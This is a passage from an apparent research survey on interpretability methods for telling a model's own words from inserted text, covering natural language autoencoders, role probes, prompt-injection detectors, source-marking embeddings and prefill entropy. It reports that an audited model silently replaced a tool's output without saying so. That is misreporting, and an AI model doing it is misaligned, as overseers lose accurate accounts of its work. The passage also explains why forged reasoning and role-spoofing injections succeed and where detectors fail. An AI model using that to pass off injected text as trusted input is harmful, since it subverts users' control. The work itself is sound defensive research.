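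Emotions present the same problem. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person or the Assistant, the character the model plays in a chat. A high fear score for the pasted sentence could therefore reflect either Dad's fear or the Assistant's.

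The position of a reading helps somewhat in telling whether it shows the text or the model's response. Emotion scores at the user's last token correlated only weakly with scores at the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.11). Scores at the colon better predicted the emotion of the reply (r = 0.87, against 0.59 at the user's last token), but they don't show what happened at a particular word of the user's message.

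### Decoders that write sentences

A projection gives only a number, which doesn't show who is afraid, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know from the source text, such as what a system prompt contained.

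Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need those answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them on three Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.6. An NLA has two parts, both starting from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a word's embedding and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error, and the team reports the fraction of variance explained:

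$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The verbalizer produced nonsense without initial training, so the team first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

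An NLA thus begins as a summarizer of the input, and its later training rewards any description that helps the reconstructor, whether it concerns the text or the model's response. This is a serious drawback for studying inserted text, because the researcher already has the text and learns nothing from a decoder that only restates it.

### Do decoders only restate the input?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this objection on two earlier decoders. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a prompt that asks about it and needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), an early decoder of the activation-oracle type, learns to answer questions from the activations at all positions. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency. For comparison, the team gave the same language model the original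 text and the question, with no activations. The average accuracies over six tasks were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The decoders did no better overall than the text-only reader. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations and answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This method roughly matched LIT on most tasks, so LIT could have succeeded by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

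A third experiment tried to separate the target model's knowledge from the decoder's. The team taught the target model invented facts about fictional people, such as their favorite foods. Decoders that had not learned these facts scored zero on all six attributes. When only the decoder had learned such facts, it still gave the "correct" answers 12 to 50 percent of the time. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. A linear probe on the target's activations also did poorly, with 18 to 38 percent accuracy, so the activations may not have held the facts in an easily readable form. The experiment is therefore better evidence that decoders add their own knowledge than that they miss what the activations contain.

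NLAs, which are newer than these decoders, have a related weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether their explanations could single out the true account of an activation in 40 conversations. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons with fluent rivals that changed one, two or four claims to false ones, where chance is 50 percent. Reconstruction rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, and a false description can do that too. An NLA's description could identify the activation at "out" in the pasted sentence and still be wrong about who is afraid.

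False claims are common enough that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for themes. If a text mentions a dynasty, for example, the explanation may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the original NLA study found that false claims about the input did not become rarer with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made explanations better for predicting a model's behavior but also added more unsupported details.

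An NLA's explanations also seem to depend heavily on how it was initialized. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared NLAs initialized with plausible guesses about the text to NLAs initialized with implausible ones, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. Reinforcement learning lowered the plausibility of explanations from 21 to 7.6 percent for NLAs that started with plausible guesses, and raised it only from 0.08 to 0.7 percent for those that started with implausible ones. If larger models behave the same way, much of what makes an explanation sensible comes from the initial training on text, and the activations contribute less than they appear to.

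There is also evidence that NLAs can reveal more than the input. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian when a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night. The NLA explanations described the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka". Someone reading only the English text would have had little reason to mention Russian at that point. When the team changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They eventually found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in other languages. However, when Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator the J-lens for the same transcript, it found no Russian-specific words at those early positions. The behavior and the training data support the general hypothesis that the model associated the message with Russian, but they don't establish where in the message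 that representation began.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested an explanation by intervening on the model's activations. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions of the explanation, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The steering worked about half the time, producing endings such as "mouse" or "house". This links the explanation to the model's plan for a line that was not yet in the text.

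Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closest to answering the critics. Mossing also worked on the original NLA study. They test whether NLAs can reveal knowledge a model hasn't stated, tell whether a hint misled it, and catch a fabrication it doesn't disclose. These are better tests than asking for facts in the input, because the answer depends on what the model did with the text. The results improved when they let NLAs read several layers and positions and made changes that reduced false claims. They also found that scores on all the tests improve early in training, but long training can then lower some of them. Chen instead changes the training objective so that the verbalizer learns from the whole range of activations compatible with an explanation. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the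 growth of unsupported details.

### Three controls

One control is to keep the passage fixed and change what comes before it. Gurnee and colleagues put a question before the same passage, asking for either the next word or its part of speech. Words for "adjective" reached the J-lens top ten at three positions in the passage after the part-of-speech question, and at none after the next-word question. Yet the model answered the next-word question with an adjective, "unacceptable", so it had used the property without the label appearing in the readout. Because the passage was the same both times, its words can't explain the difference between the readouts. The model's prediction of its answer still could, since "adjective" was the right answer to the part-of-speech question.

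As with the BBH prompts, a reading taken before the passage can show that the signal was already there. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. "Secret" appeared in the J-lens immediately after the wrong output, so it could be a response to that output, but the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, could also explain it. Gurnee and colleagues trace "hiding", which appeared before the output arrived, to that prompt.

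Another control is Li and colleagues' text-only reader, a capable language model that is given the same text, up to the same position, and asked the same question. If it does as well as the activation readout, the result is not evidence that the readout found anything beyond the text. The target model may still have made an assessment, but one that is easy to guess from the text. For example, a text-only reader would also guess that 8,000 mg of Tylenol would alarm an assistant. The most informative cases are those where the model's response is hard to guess from the text, and Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs to which two models respond differently.

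Running the same text through the base model and the post-trained model changes only the weights. If both give the same readout, it probably reflects something that doesn't depend on the Assistant's role, such as the words or a person's state. If the readouts differ, post-training is responsible, but it may have changed how the network stores a judgment without changing the judgment itself. The comparison is more informative with two versions of the text, as in the Tylenol experiment, where only the post-trained model's readout changed with the dose. A general shift toward safety words after post-training would not explain that result, because it would have affected both doses alike.

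## How does the network represent whose words it is reading?

A web page that an assistant retrieves may contain the sentence "Please translate this page into French." The assistant should comply if the user typed that sentence, but on the page it is only part of the text. The words are identical in both cases, so the network has to infer their source from cues such as the role marker and the style. A model that misidentifies the source may follow a prompt injection.

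### Role probes

A probe for the source that is trained on real conversations, with every token labeled by role, could succeed by recognizing style alone. In these conversations the markers and the writing style go together, since users mostly ask questions and reasoning is mostly deliberation.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this by holding the text constant. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one inside the markers of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They recorded the activations at the passage's tokens, excluding the markers, and trained a classifier at each layer to predict the role. Because the words are the same in all five versions, the classifier can use only what attention has carried over from the marker. In many chat templates, replies come after the reasoning,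 so the team also added random filler to prevent the classifier from inferring the role from position.

At layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the classifier returns a probability for each role $r$:

$$P_\ell(r \mid h_{\ell,t}) = \frac{\exp(w_{\ell,r} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r})}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{\ell,r'} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r'})}, \qquad \text{CoTness}_\ell(t) = P_\ell(\text{reasoning} \mid h_{\ell,t})$$

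CoTness, from "chain of thought", is the probability the classifier gives to the reasoning role. Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the probabilities for the other roles. These probabilities add up to 1, so the classifier must favor some role. It has no option for "none of these" or "a user quoting somebody's reasoning".

### When style and marker disagree

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then removed all the markers, and finally put the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and replies, inside a user marker. At the middle layer, the average scores were:

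| Markers | CoTness of the reasoning | Userness of the user's messages | Assistantness of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything marked as user | 85% | 82% | 92% |

If the marker determined the representation, the reasoning in the last row would have had high Userness. It had 2 percent.

The team repeated the test with 200 conversations on four open-weight models, using replies that each model had written itself. This time they marked everything as a tool result, as if the conversation had come from a web page. The scores for the users' messages were:

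| Model | Userness, marked as user | Userness, marked as tool | Toolness, marked as tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong marker lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. The models' replies still scored 85 to 98 percent on Assistantness when placed inside the tool marker. The pattern held across layers, so it doesn't depend on reading activations from the middle of the network.

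For the system role, position mattered more than the marker. The team removed the markers from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system prompt at token 100. In gpt-oss-20b, that prompt had a Systemness of about 5 percent, while unmarked text at the start had nearly 100 percent. Position was unrelated to role in the classifier's training data, so the classifier couldn't have learned this pattern there. The model could have learned it from ordinary conversations, which usually begin with the system prompt.

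### What does CoTness measure?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the network encodes reasoning style and the reasoning marker as the same feature, and that a model treats text written in the style of its reasoning as its own. A footnote weakens the first claim to "overlapping linear projections", which could still let the network distinguish the two. Suppose the marker shifts an activation by (1, 1) and the style shifts it by (3, 0). A probe that adds the two numbers gives 2 for the marker and 3 for the style, so it responds to both. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0 for the marker and 3 for the style, which tells them apart. Later layers could use this difference even though the probe can't.

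One of the team's own results counts against the second claim. They placed imitations of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning in user messages that made harmful requests. The imitations had an average CoTness of 79 percent, against 68 percent for the model's real reasoning. If CoTness measured authorship, the imitations should not have scored higher. Their score is easier to explain if CoTness measures how typical a text is of reasoning, because an imitation can exaggerate the style. The training procedure is also consistent with this interpretation. The network can use a reasoning marker to predict what kind of text will follow, and a classifier trained on neutral passages may have learned to detect that prediction.

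A model's own answer about where a text came from can also differ from what a probe indicates. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which the user quoted text from a tool result containing an injected instruction and asked, in effect, "Did I send this?" Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B attributed the text to the wrong source every time, and role probes flagged all 1,000 tool results as containing text that didn't look like tool output. After the experimenters added a prefix to the injection, the wrong attributions fell to 0 percent for Gemma and 25 percent for Qwen, but the probes still flagged every case because the activations at those tokens still resembled another role.

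### Comparing activations before and after a document

Role probes look at the inserted words themselves. Another approach is to measure how much a document changes the network's representation of its task. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector called TaskTracker on this idea. They run the model once with only the user's task and once with the task and the document. Both prompts end with the same request to list the tasks the model is about to carry out, so the last token is identical. They then subtract one activation from the other at that token:

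$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell(\text{task} + \text{document}) - h_\ell(\text{task})$$

A linear probe on this difference separated clean documents from those containing an injected task. Its AUC was at least 0.99 at the best layer in each of six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on a test set that included kinds of attack absent from training. On a harder private dataset, the AUC for Phi-3 14B was 0.934, and retraining raised it to 0.989.

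The probe seems to detect more than the presence of a question. In one test on Phi-3 3.8B, the clean documents contained the same questions as the injected ones, but phrased as part of the article and followed by an answer. The probe's AUC was 0.577 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23. In another test, Mixtral 8x7B had to summarize logs of real conversations, which are full of requests. A distance computed from the activations averaged 1.15 when the prompt said only that the text was a conversation. When the prompt strongly told the model to ignore any instructions in the same logs, the average fell to 0.54, about the level of clean documents, so the logs' words can't explain the drop.

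Yet the distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task. Abdelnabi and colleagues also say it is unclear what the activations capture, and that success in early layers may reflect structural cues rather than meaning. TaskTracker is therefore better evidence that a network detects a second request than that it treats the request as the user's.

### Re-testing the detectors with matched templates

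A template confound can inflate the score of any detector of this kind. If the attacks and the harmless prompts come from datasets with different layouts, a probe can score almost perfectly by recognizing the layout. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, put 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless documents into the same layout, a user message with a task followed by external content. They adapted five methods to this layout, not including TaskTracker, and tested them on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

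Their AUC values (which they call AUROC) always compare attacks with the 1,000 harmless prompts. Below, "all" includes every attack, "followed" includes only attacks whose instruction the model carried out, and "not followed" includes the rest.

| Method and what it measures | Qwen: all | Followed | Not followed | Gemma: all | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens classifier: words related to attacks | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
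| PIShield: a probe for injections at the last prompt token | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker: attention drawn from the task to the external text | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe: Systemness of the external text | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe: whether a tool result contained an injection | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

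Attention Tracker's 0.949 measures how well it ranked attacks that worked above harmless text. No value directly compares attacks the model followed with attacks it resisted, so the 0.949 doesn't show how accurately Attention Tracker could tell which attacks would work.

All five signals stay above chance overall, but none is reliable on both models. The J-lens does worst on attacks the model follows, where detection matters most. On Gemma, it can't distinguish them from harmless prompts. This limits what we can infer from Claude Opus 4.5, where "injection" and "fake" ranked highly in the J-lens at fabricated search results. Such words may appear mainly when a model recognizes an attack and is therefore likely to resist it. Some of the J-lens classifier's advantage on resisted attacks may also come from the reply, because its features include the first 20 tokens of the response, which may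 already contain an objection.

The role probe did better on followed attacks on both models, which fits the idea that text gains influence when its representation resembles that of a more trusted role. But Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness in a user message, while Ye and colleagues had measured Userness in tool results and CoTness in forged reasoning, so the result neither replicates nor refutes the earlier work. Differences in where the external text begins could also affect the score if Systemness depends on position in these models, as it does in gpt-oss-20b.

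The wording of the attacks is another confound. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions built from a common recipe. These versions make up 234 of the 569 followed attacks on Gemma (41 percent), so a detector could score higher on Gemma by responding to their shared wording. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800 (7 percent), too few to explain Attention Tracker's large gap between followed and resisted attacks.

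The experiment shows that a high score for detecting injections is little evidence that a detector can catch the ones that work. It doesn't isolate the effect of matching the templates, so it can't show how much of any earlier detector's score came from the layout.

### Marking the source in the embedding

All of this follows from a design in which the network receives only tokens. Some researchers have changed the design so that software also gives the network the source of each token.

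One method adds a learned vector to the embedding of every token from a given source. These vectors are called segment embeddings, and Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), a method from 2024, uses them to separate levels of authority. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding instead. If $E(x_t)$ is the usual embedding of token $x_t$, the two methods treat external data as follows:

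$$\text{ISE: } h_{0,t} = E(x_t) + s_{\text{data}}, \qquad \text{ASIDE: } h_{0,t} = R\,E(x_t)$$

The rotation $R$ takes the embedding's numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). It is fixed and adds no parameters. In ASIDE, instructions keep their ordinary embeddings, and the model learns during fine-tuning to use the difference between ordinary and rotated embeddings.

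Section 1's formula then needs another input. If $r_t$ is the source that the software assigns to token $t$, the activations are

$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell\big((x_1, r_1), \dots, (x_t, r_t)\big).$$

ASIDE marks each token by the channel it came through, so the same sentence gives different activations from the bottom of the network up depending on its channel. Imitating another style can't change the mark. A researcher who replays a transcript therefore needs the marks as well as the tokens. However, the mark records the channel, not the author, so if a user copies a stranger's email into the instruction field, the network receives it as an instruction. ASIDE also uses only two categories, so it wouldn't distinguish a model's own words from a prefill unless somebody added a mark for that.

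Zverev and colleagues trained probes to separate instruction tokens from data tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. In ordinary versions of the model, the probes became reliable only after several layers. With ISE and ASIDE, they were perfect at the embedding. ASIDE kept the highest accuracy throughout, but ISE's accuracy fell to about the ordinary model's level in later layers, so marking tokens at the input doesn't guarantee that later layers preserve the distinction.

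The behavioral results follow the same pattern. Averaged over six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, injected instructions in the BIPIA-text benchmark succeeded 14.7 percent of the time with ordinary models and 4.9 percent with ASIDE, while ISE brought almost no improvement. On the StruQ-ID benchmark, ASIDE reduced the success rate from 45.6 to 28.1 percent. The gains were uneven, and Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE on a harder version of StruQ. Explicitly marking the source of text makes that information available to the network, but the network still has to learn to act on it, and in these experiments it did so only partly.

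### Does the representation change what the model does?

Ye and colleagues argue that models act on confused roles, and their main evidence is that CoTness and Userness predict which attacks succeed. They pooled 626 forged passages, half in the style of the model's reasoning and half rewritten in ordinary prose with the same argument. In the group with the lowest CoTness, 9 percent succeeded, compared with 90 percent in the highest. In another 1,000 attempts, they injected the same request into a web page and varied only the text around it. Success rose from 2 percent at the lowest Userness to 70 percent at the highest. Userness still predicted success when they controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed. They estimate that each 10-point increase in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

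These results show that the scores carry information about behavior, but every change in score came from a change in the text. Rewriting the forged reasoning lowered its CoTness from 79 to 29 percent and its success rate from 61 to 10 percent, but it may also have made the text sound less authoritative or less like a finished decision. Any of these changes could have caused the drop in success.

A causal test has to change the representation without changing the words. Zverev and colleagues did this in an ASIDE model, using 1,000 prompts with an instruction hidden in the data. They gave only that instruction's tokens instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings, and the model followed the hidden instruction almost twice as often. This is good evidence that a representation of source can affect whether a model follows an instruction, although this model was built to mark source explicitly.

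In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in ordinary networks that separates instructions from data. Their prompts asked the model either to follow a sentence such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" or to summarize it. At the last token before the model acted, a probe distinguished the two cases with an AUC of 0.924 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks that held in training. A classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored about 0.51.

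They then ran Qwen on 100 pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation. They replaced the activation's component along the role direction in one prompt with the component from the other. Doing this at layers 8 to 16 never changed the model's choice of tool. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82 to 98 percent of cases, while replacing everything except that component changed it in only 4 to 7 percent. So role was readable several layers before a change along its direction had much effect.

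That direction's meaning in the later layers is less clear. Both prompts in each pair were genuine user instructions, so if the direction encoded only the source, its value should have been nearly the same in both, and swapping it should have had little effect. Instead, the model switched tools, which suggests that the direction also encodes the model's next action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap tests sensitivity to the direction and doesn't isolate differences in role.

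The team also moved activations along the same direction, away from "instruction", wherever the activations exceeded the average for harmless prompts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the success rate of injected commands from 46 to 26 percent without lowering accuracy on harmless tasks. The edit subtracted 32 times the excess, so an activation 0.5 above the average would end up 15.5 below it. An effect from such a strong edit shows that the direction can influence obedience, but not that normal variation along it does. On the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team couldn't distinguish the effect from chance.

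*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) identifies coordinates that mark a message as the model's own in some chat models. When the experimenters installed these coordinates in a user's message, the model claimed to have written it. This links the coordinates to what the model says about authorship, but not necessarily to how much it relies on the text.

The missing experiment on CoTness would leave a forged passage in place and shift its activations until they scored like ordinary user text. If the model then stopped relying on the passage, and shifts of the same size in random directions had no such effect, the CoTness representation would be a likely cause of that reliance. Doing the same to the model's real reasoning would show whether the model relies on it for the same reason.

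## Do activations change when words in the model's own turn are not its own?

A prefill carries the assistant's role marker, so the marker doesn't show that somebody else wrote the text. If the style is also plausible, the main remaining clue is how well each word matches what the model would have written.

Any change of words changes the activations, so a difference between two passages is weak evidence that a model processes its own text differently. A consistent difference between its own answers and other models' answers to the same questions would be stronger evidence. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such a difference in experiments published in May 2026. They measured the entropy of a model's next-token predictions as it processed each text, then looked for the activations responsible for the differences in entropy.

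### Five models and five sets of answers

Five chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, DeepSeek and Yi-1.5) answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?" Each model then processed all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers.

Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on a different set of answers, so the pattern doesn't arise just because Llama's answers were easier to predict than the rest. If it did, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

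The team also gave the five sets to Llama in three formats: as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and with no chat template. Llama had the lowest entropy on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The assistant format also lowered entropy on the other models' answers, so both the words and the assistant label had an effect. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on all five sets, and the format changed its entropy only modestly.

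The effect also appears when models play personas other than the default assistant. With instructions to play a pirate or a scientist, each of the five models still had its lowest entropy on its own text. In another test, Llama wrote answers under eight personas and then processed them under each of the eight. Entropy was lowest when the two personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant.

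The effect of a mismatched persona also fades as the text goes on. In a companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct describe its thoughts about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then replayed each reply under a prompt for an ordinary helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprise was two to three times as high as under the original prompt, but the difference had narrowed by token 80. Earlier tokens of an out-of-character passage make later ones easier to predict, so a long prefill may look foreign mainly at its beginning.

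### Model size and training stage

Asvin G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison at four model sizes. Near 2 billion parameters, models had about the same entropy on their own answers as on the five sets from the larger models, or slightly more. The drop in entropy on a model's own text grew with each size class and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats near 70 billion parameters. A drop of 0.1 nats reduces the effective number of equally likely next tokens by about 10 percent, and a drop of 0.4 nats by about a third.

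OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, let the team follow the effect through training, because its developers released checkpoints from each stage:

| Checkpoint | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher in the other two formats |
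| After direct preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | Lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower still, with the largest change outside the assistant's turn |

The first two kinds of post-training use answers that were already written, so a model can acquire the effect without training on its own output. This surprised Asvin G. and Lindsey, who don't have a full explanation for it.

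Both trends have a weakness that the five-by-five comparison avoids. Each checkpoint wrote its own text while the other models' answers stayed the same, so a later checkpoint may have lower entropy on its own text partly because it writes more predictably. The trend with size has the same problem, since a 2-billion-parameter model's answers may be rougher than those of the large models it was compared with.

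The paper's abstract reports a much larger difference than 0.1 to 0.4 nats, with on-policy entropy 3 to 4 times lower than off-policy entropy across model families and sizes. That ratio can't describe the difference between a model's own answers and another model's answers in the same format, because this difference was absent near 2 billion parameters. The ratio makes sense only if it also includes differences of role and format. In an extreme example from the paper, Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without a chat template. That is a ratio of 87, but the two texts differ in author, subject, role and formatting. For a prefill in the assistant's turn, the relevant figure is 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

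### How surprise affects the next prediction

To explain why a model is more certain after its own words, Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the network registers how surprising each incoming token is and becomes more or less certain accordingly.

Some of this happens even in a base model. The team had base Llama continue web text at different temperatures. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the model's entropy stayed about level as the text grew longer. Entropy fell at lower temperatures, which favor likely tokens, and rose at a high temperature.

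For a more controlled test, they kept the context fixed and appended a single token, chosen from anywhere between the most likely and the quite unlikely. If $S$ is the surprise of that token, $H$ the entropy before it and $H'$ the entropy after it, the results roughly followed a line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar for the chat model at the start of a reply, the chat model on web text, and the base model on web text. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero on web text in both models and strongly negative at the start of a reply.

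The soup example from earlier, with its entropy of 0.80 nats, shows what the constant does. Suppose that $a$ is 0.2 and that $\beta$ is −0.3 in a chat and 0 elsewhere (values invented for the illustration):

| Word after "The soup was too" | Excess surprise, $(S-H)/H$ | Next entropy, web text | Next entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | −0.56 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| salty | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| cold | 1.87 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
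| Average, weighted by probability | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

A typical sampled word leaves the entropy unchanged on web text but lowers it in a chat, where only a surprising word such as "cold" raises it. Another writer's words are more often surprising, so they would tend to keep the entropy higher.

The negative constant may have more to do with how replies begin than with chats in general. In the chat condition, the appended token was always the first word of the reply, and that word often determines what kind of reply follows. Taking the same measurement in the middle of a reply would show whether the drop continues.

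The team grouped Llama's activations at layer 21 into bins by how surprising the incoming token was, then averaged each bin. These averages, called centroids, lay along a curve in order from least to most surprising. The team then steered the model by adding half the difference between a bin's centroid and the overall average to its activations at layers 0 to 39. Steering toward high-surprise bins raised the entropy of the model's predictions, and steering toward low-surprise bins lowered it.

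Centroids sorted by the model's own entropy also formed an orderly curve, so its uncertainty is easy to read from these activations. But steering along the curve toward targets spread over 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. The surprise representation does have an effect, although the steering test doesn't measure how much of the 0.1 to 0.4 nats it accounts for.

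### Different directions for own and swapped-in turns

The centroids also give the most direct evidence that activations differ at words from another source. Asvin G. and Lindsey first compared the base model on web text with the chat model on its own replies. The directions that represented surprise and entropy in one had an average cosine similarity near zero with those in the other.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose one extra nat of surprise moves the activation by (1, 0) in one kind of text and by (0, 1) in the other. Surprise then moves the activation equally far in both, but the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.

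That comparison changed the model, the text and the format together. In a control, the team kept the chat model and conversation format fixed and replaced only the assistant's turns with replies from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The directions for the chat model's own turns and for the replacements were nearly as unrelated as before.

According to the paper's appendix, post-training seems to have changed the directions more on the model's own replies than on web text. On web text, the chat model kept most of the base model's directions, with similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities measured. On its own replies, all eight similarities were slightly or moderately negative. The paper is less clear about whether the curves kept their shape. On a scale where 1 means the same shape, the main text reports 0.2 to 0.5, while the appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of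 the eight quantities.

A much smaller model wrote the swapped-in turns, so they differed from Llama's own in more than authorship. High surprise is also rare in Llama's own replies and may occur mostly at particular places, such as the start of a sentence, whereas it can occur anywhere in another model's reply. Bins with the same surprise could therefore contain quite different kinds of words. Swapping in turns from a model of Llama's size would help, as would comparing two separate batches of Llama's own replies to see how similar the directions are when the author is the same.

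### Prefills that change the topic

Style could reveal that inserted words came from another model, so it is useful to also test words the model wrote itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey did this with eight pairs of prompts, each made up of an open prompt and a specific one. The pair discussed earlier was "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". The others covered sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions.

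They first sampled 50 answers from Llama to each open prompt at a temperature of 1. In all eight domains, the chat model chose its favorite topic more often than the base model did, and it named fewer different topics overall. Much of the choice is therefore determined before the reply begins.

Next they started Llama's reply to each prompt with the first few words of its answer to the specific prompt. After the open prompt, these words usually conflict with the model's own choice. They averaged the entropy from token 6 to token 300 over ten replies per condition. In the chat model, entropy was higher after the open prompt in all eight domains. The paper reports the opposite in one sentence, but its plots and discussion support this result. In the base model, the pattern reversed.

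A prefill of two or three words affected the model's certainty over several hundred tokens of its own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey attribute this to a conflict with a stored intention. The difference between the prompts could also explain it, because "Describe haggis" tells the model more about the task than "Think of a food", and more information could make the reply easier to predict. The effect reversed in the base model, which received the same prompts. This is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a chat model makes more use of instructions. A better control would put the model's favorite food after "Think of a food". If entropy stayed low, the conflict would be the likely cause.

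The result matters for anyone who uses prefills in tests. A researcher might write the opening of a reply to see how a model continues from a bad start, but the model then continues from a less certain state than if it had begun the reply itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested only short, simple prompts, so it is unknown how this works in long agentic sessions, where the model's words alternate with files and command output.

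### An unspoken "BUT"

Entropy measures how certain a model is but doesn't show what the conflict is about. The J-lens experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show more about that.

The team first asked Sonnet 4.5 to make choices that had no accepted right answer, such as between improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. Where the model had a clear preference, they prefilled its reply with the other option. They compared this with three other prefills: the option the model preferred, a wrong choice on behalf of someone else (such as higher food prices for a cost-of-living campaigner), and a factual error such as a wrong capital city.

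When the prefill went against the model's preference, the token "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens right after "Option A" or "Option B". It was much weaker in the three controls and in the base model. Words such as "false", "despite" and "although" were also common there, but in both models they also appeared after the factual errors and the campaigner's wrong choice.

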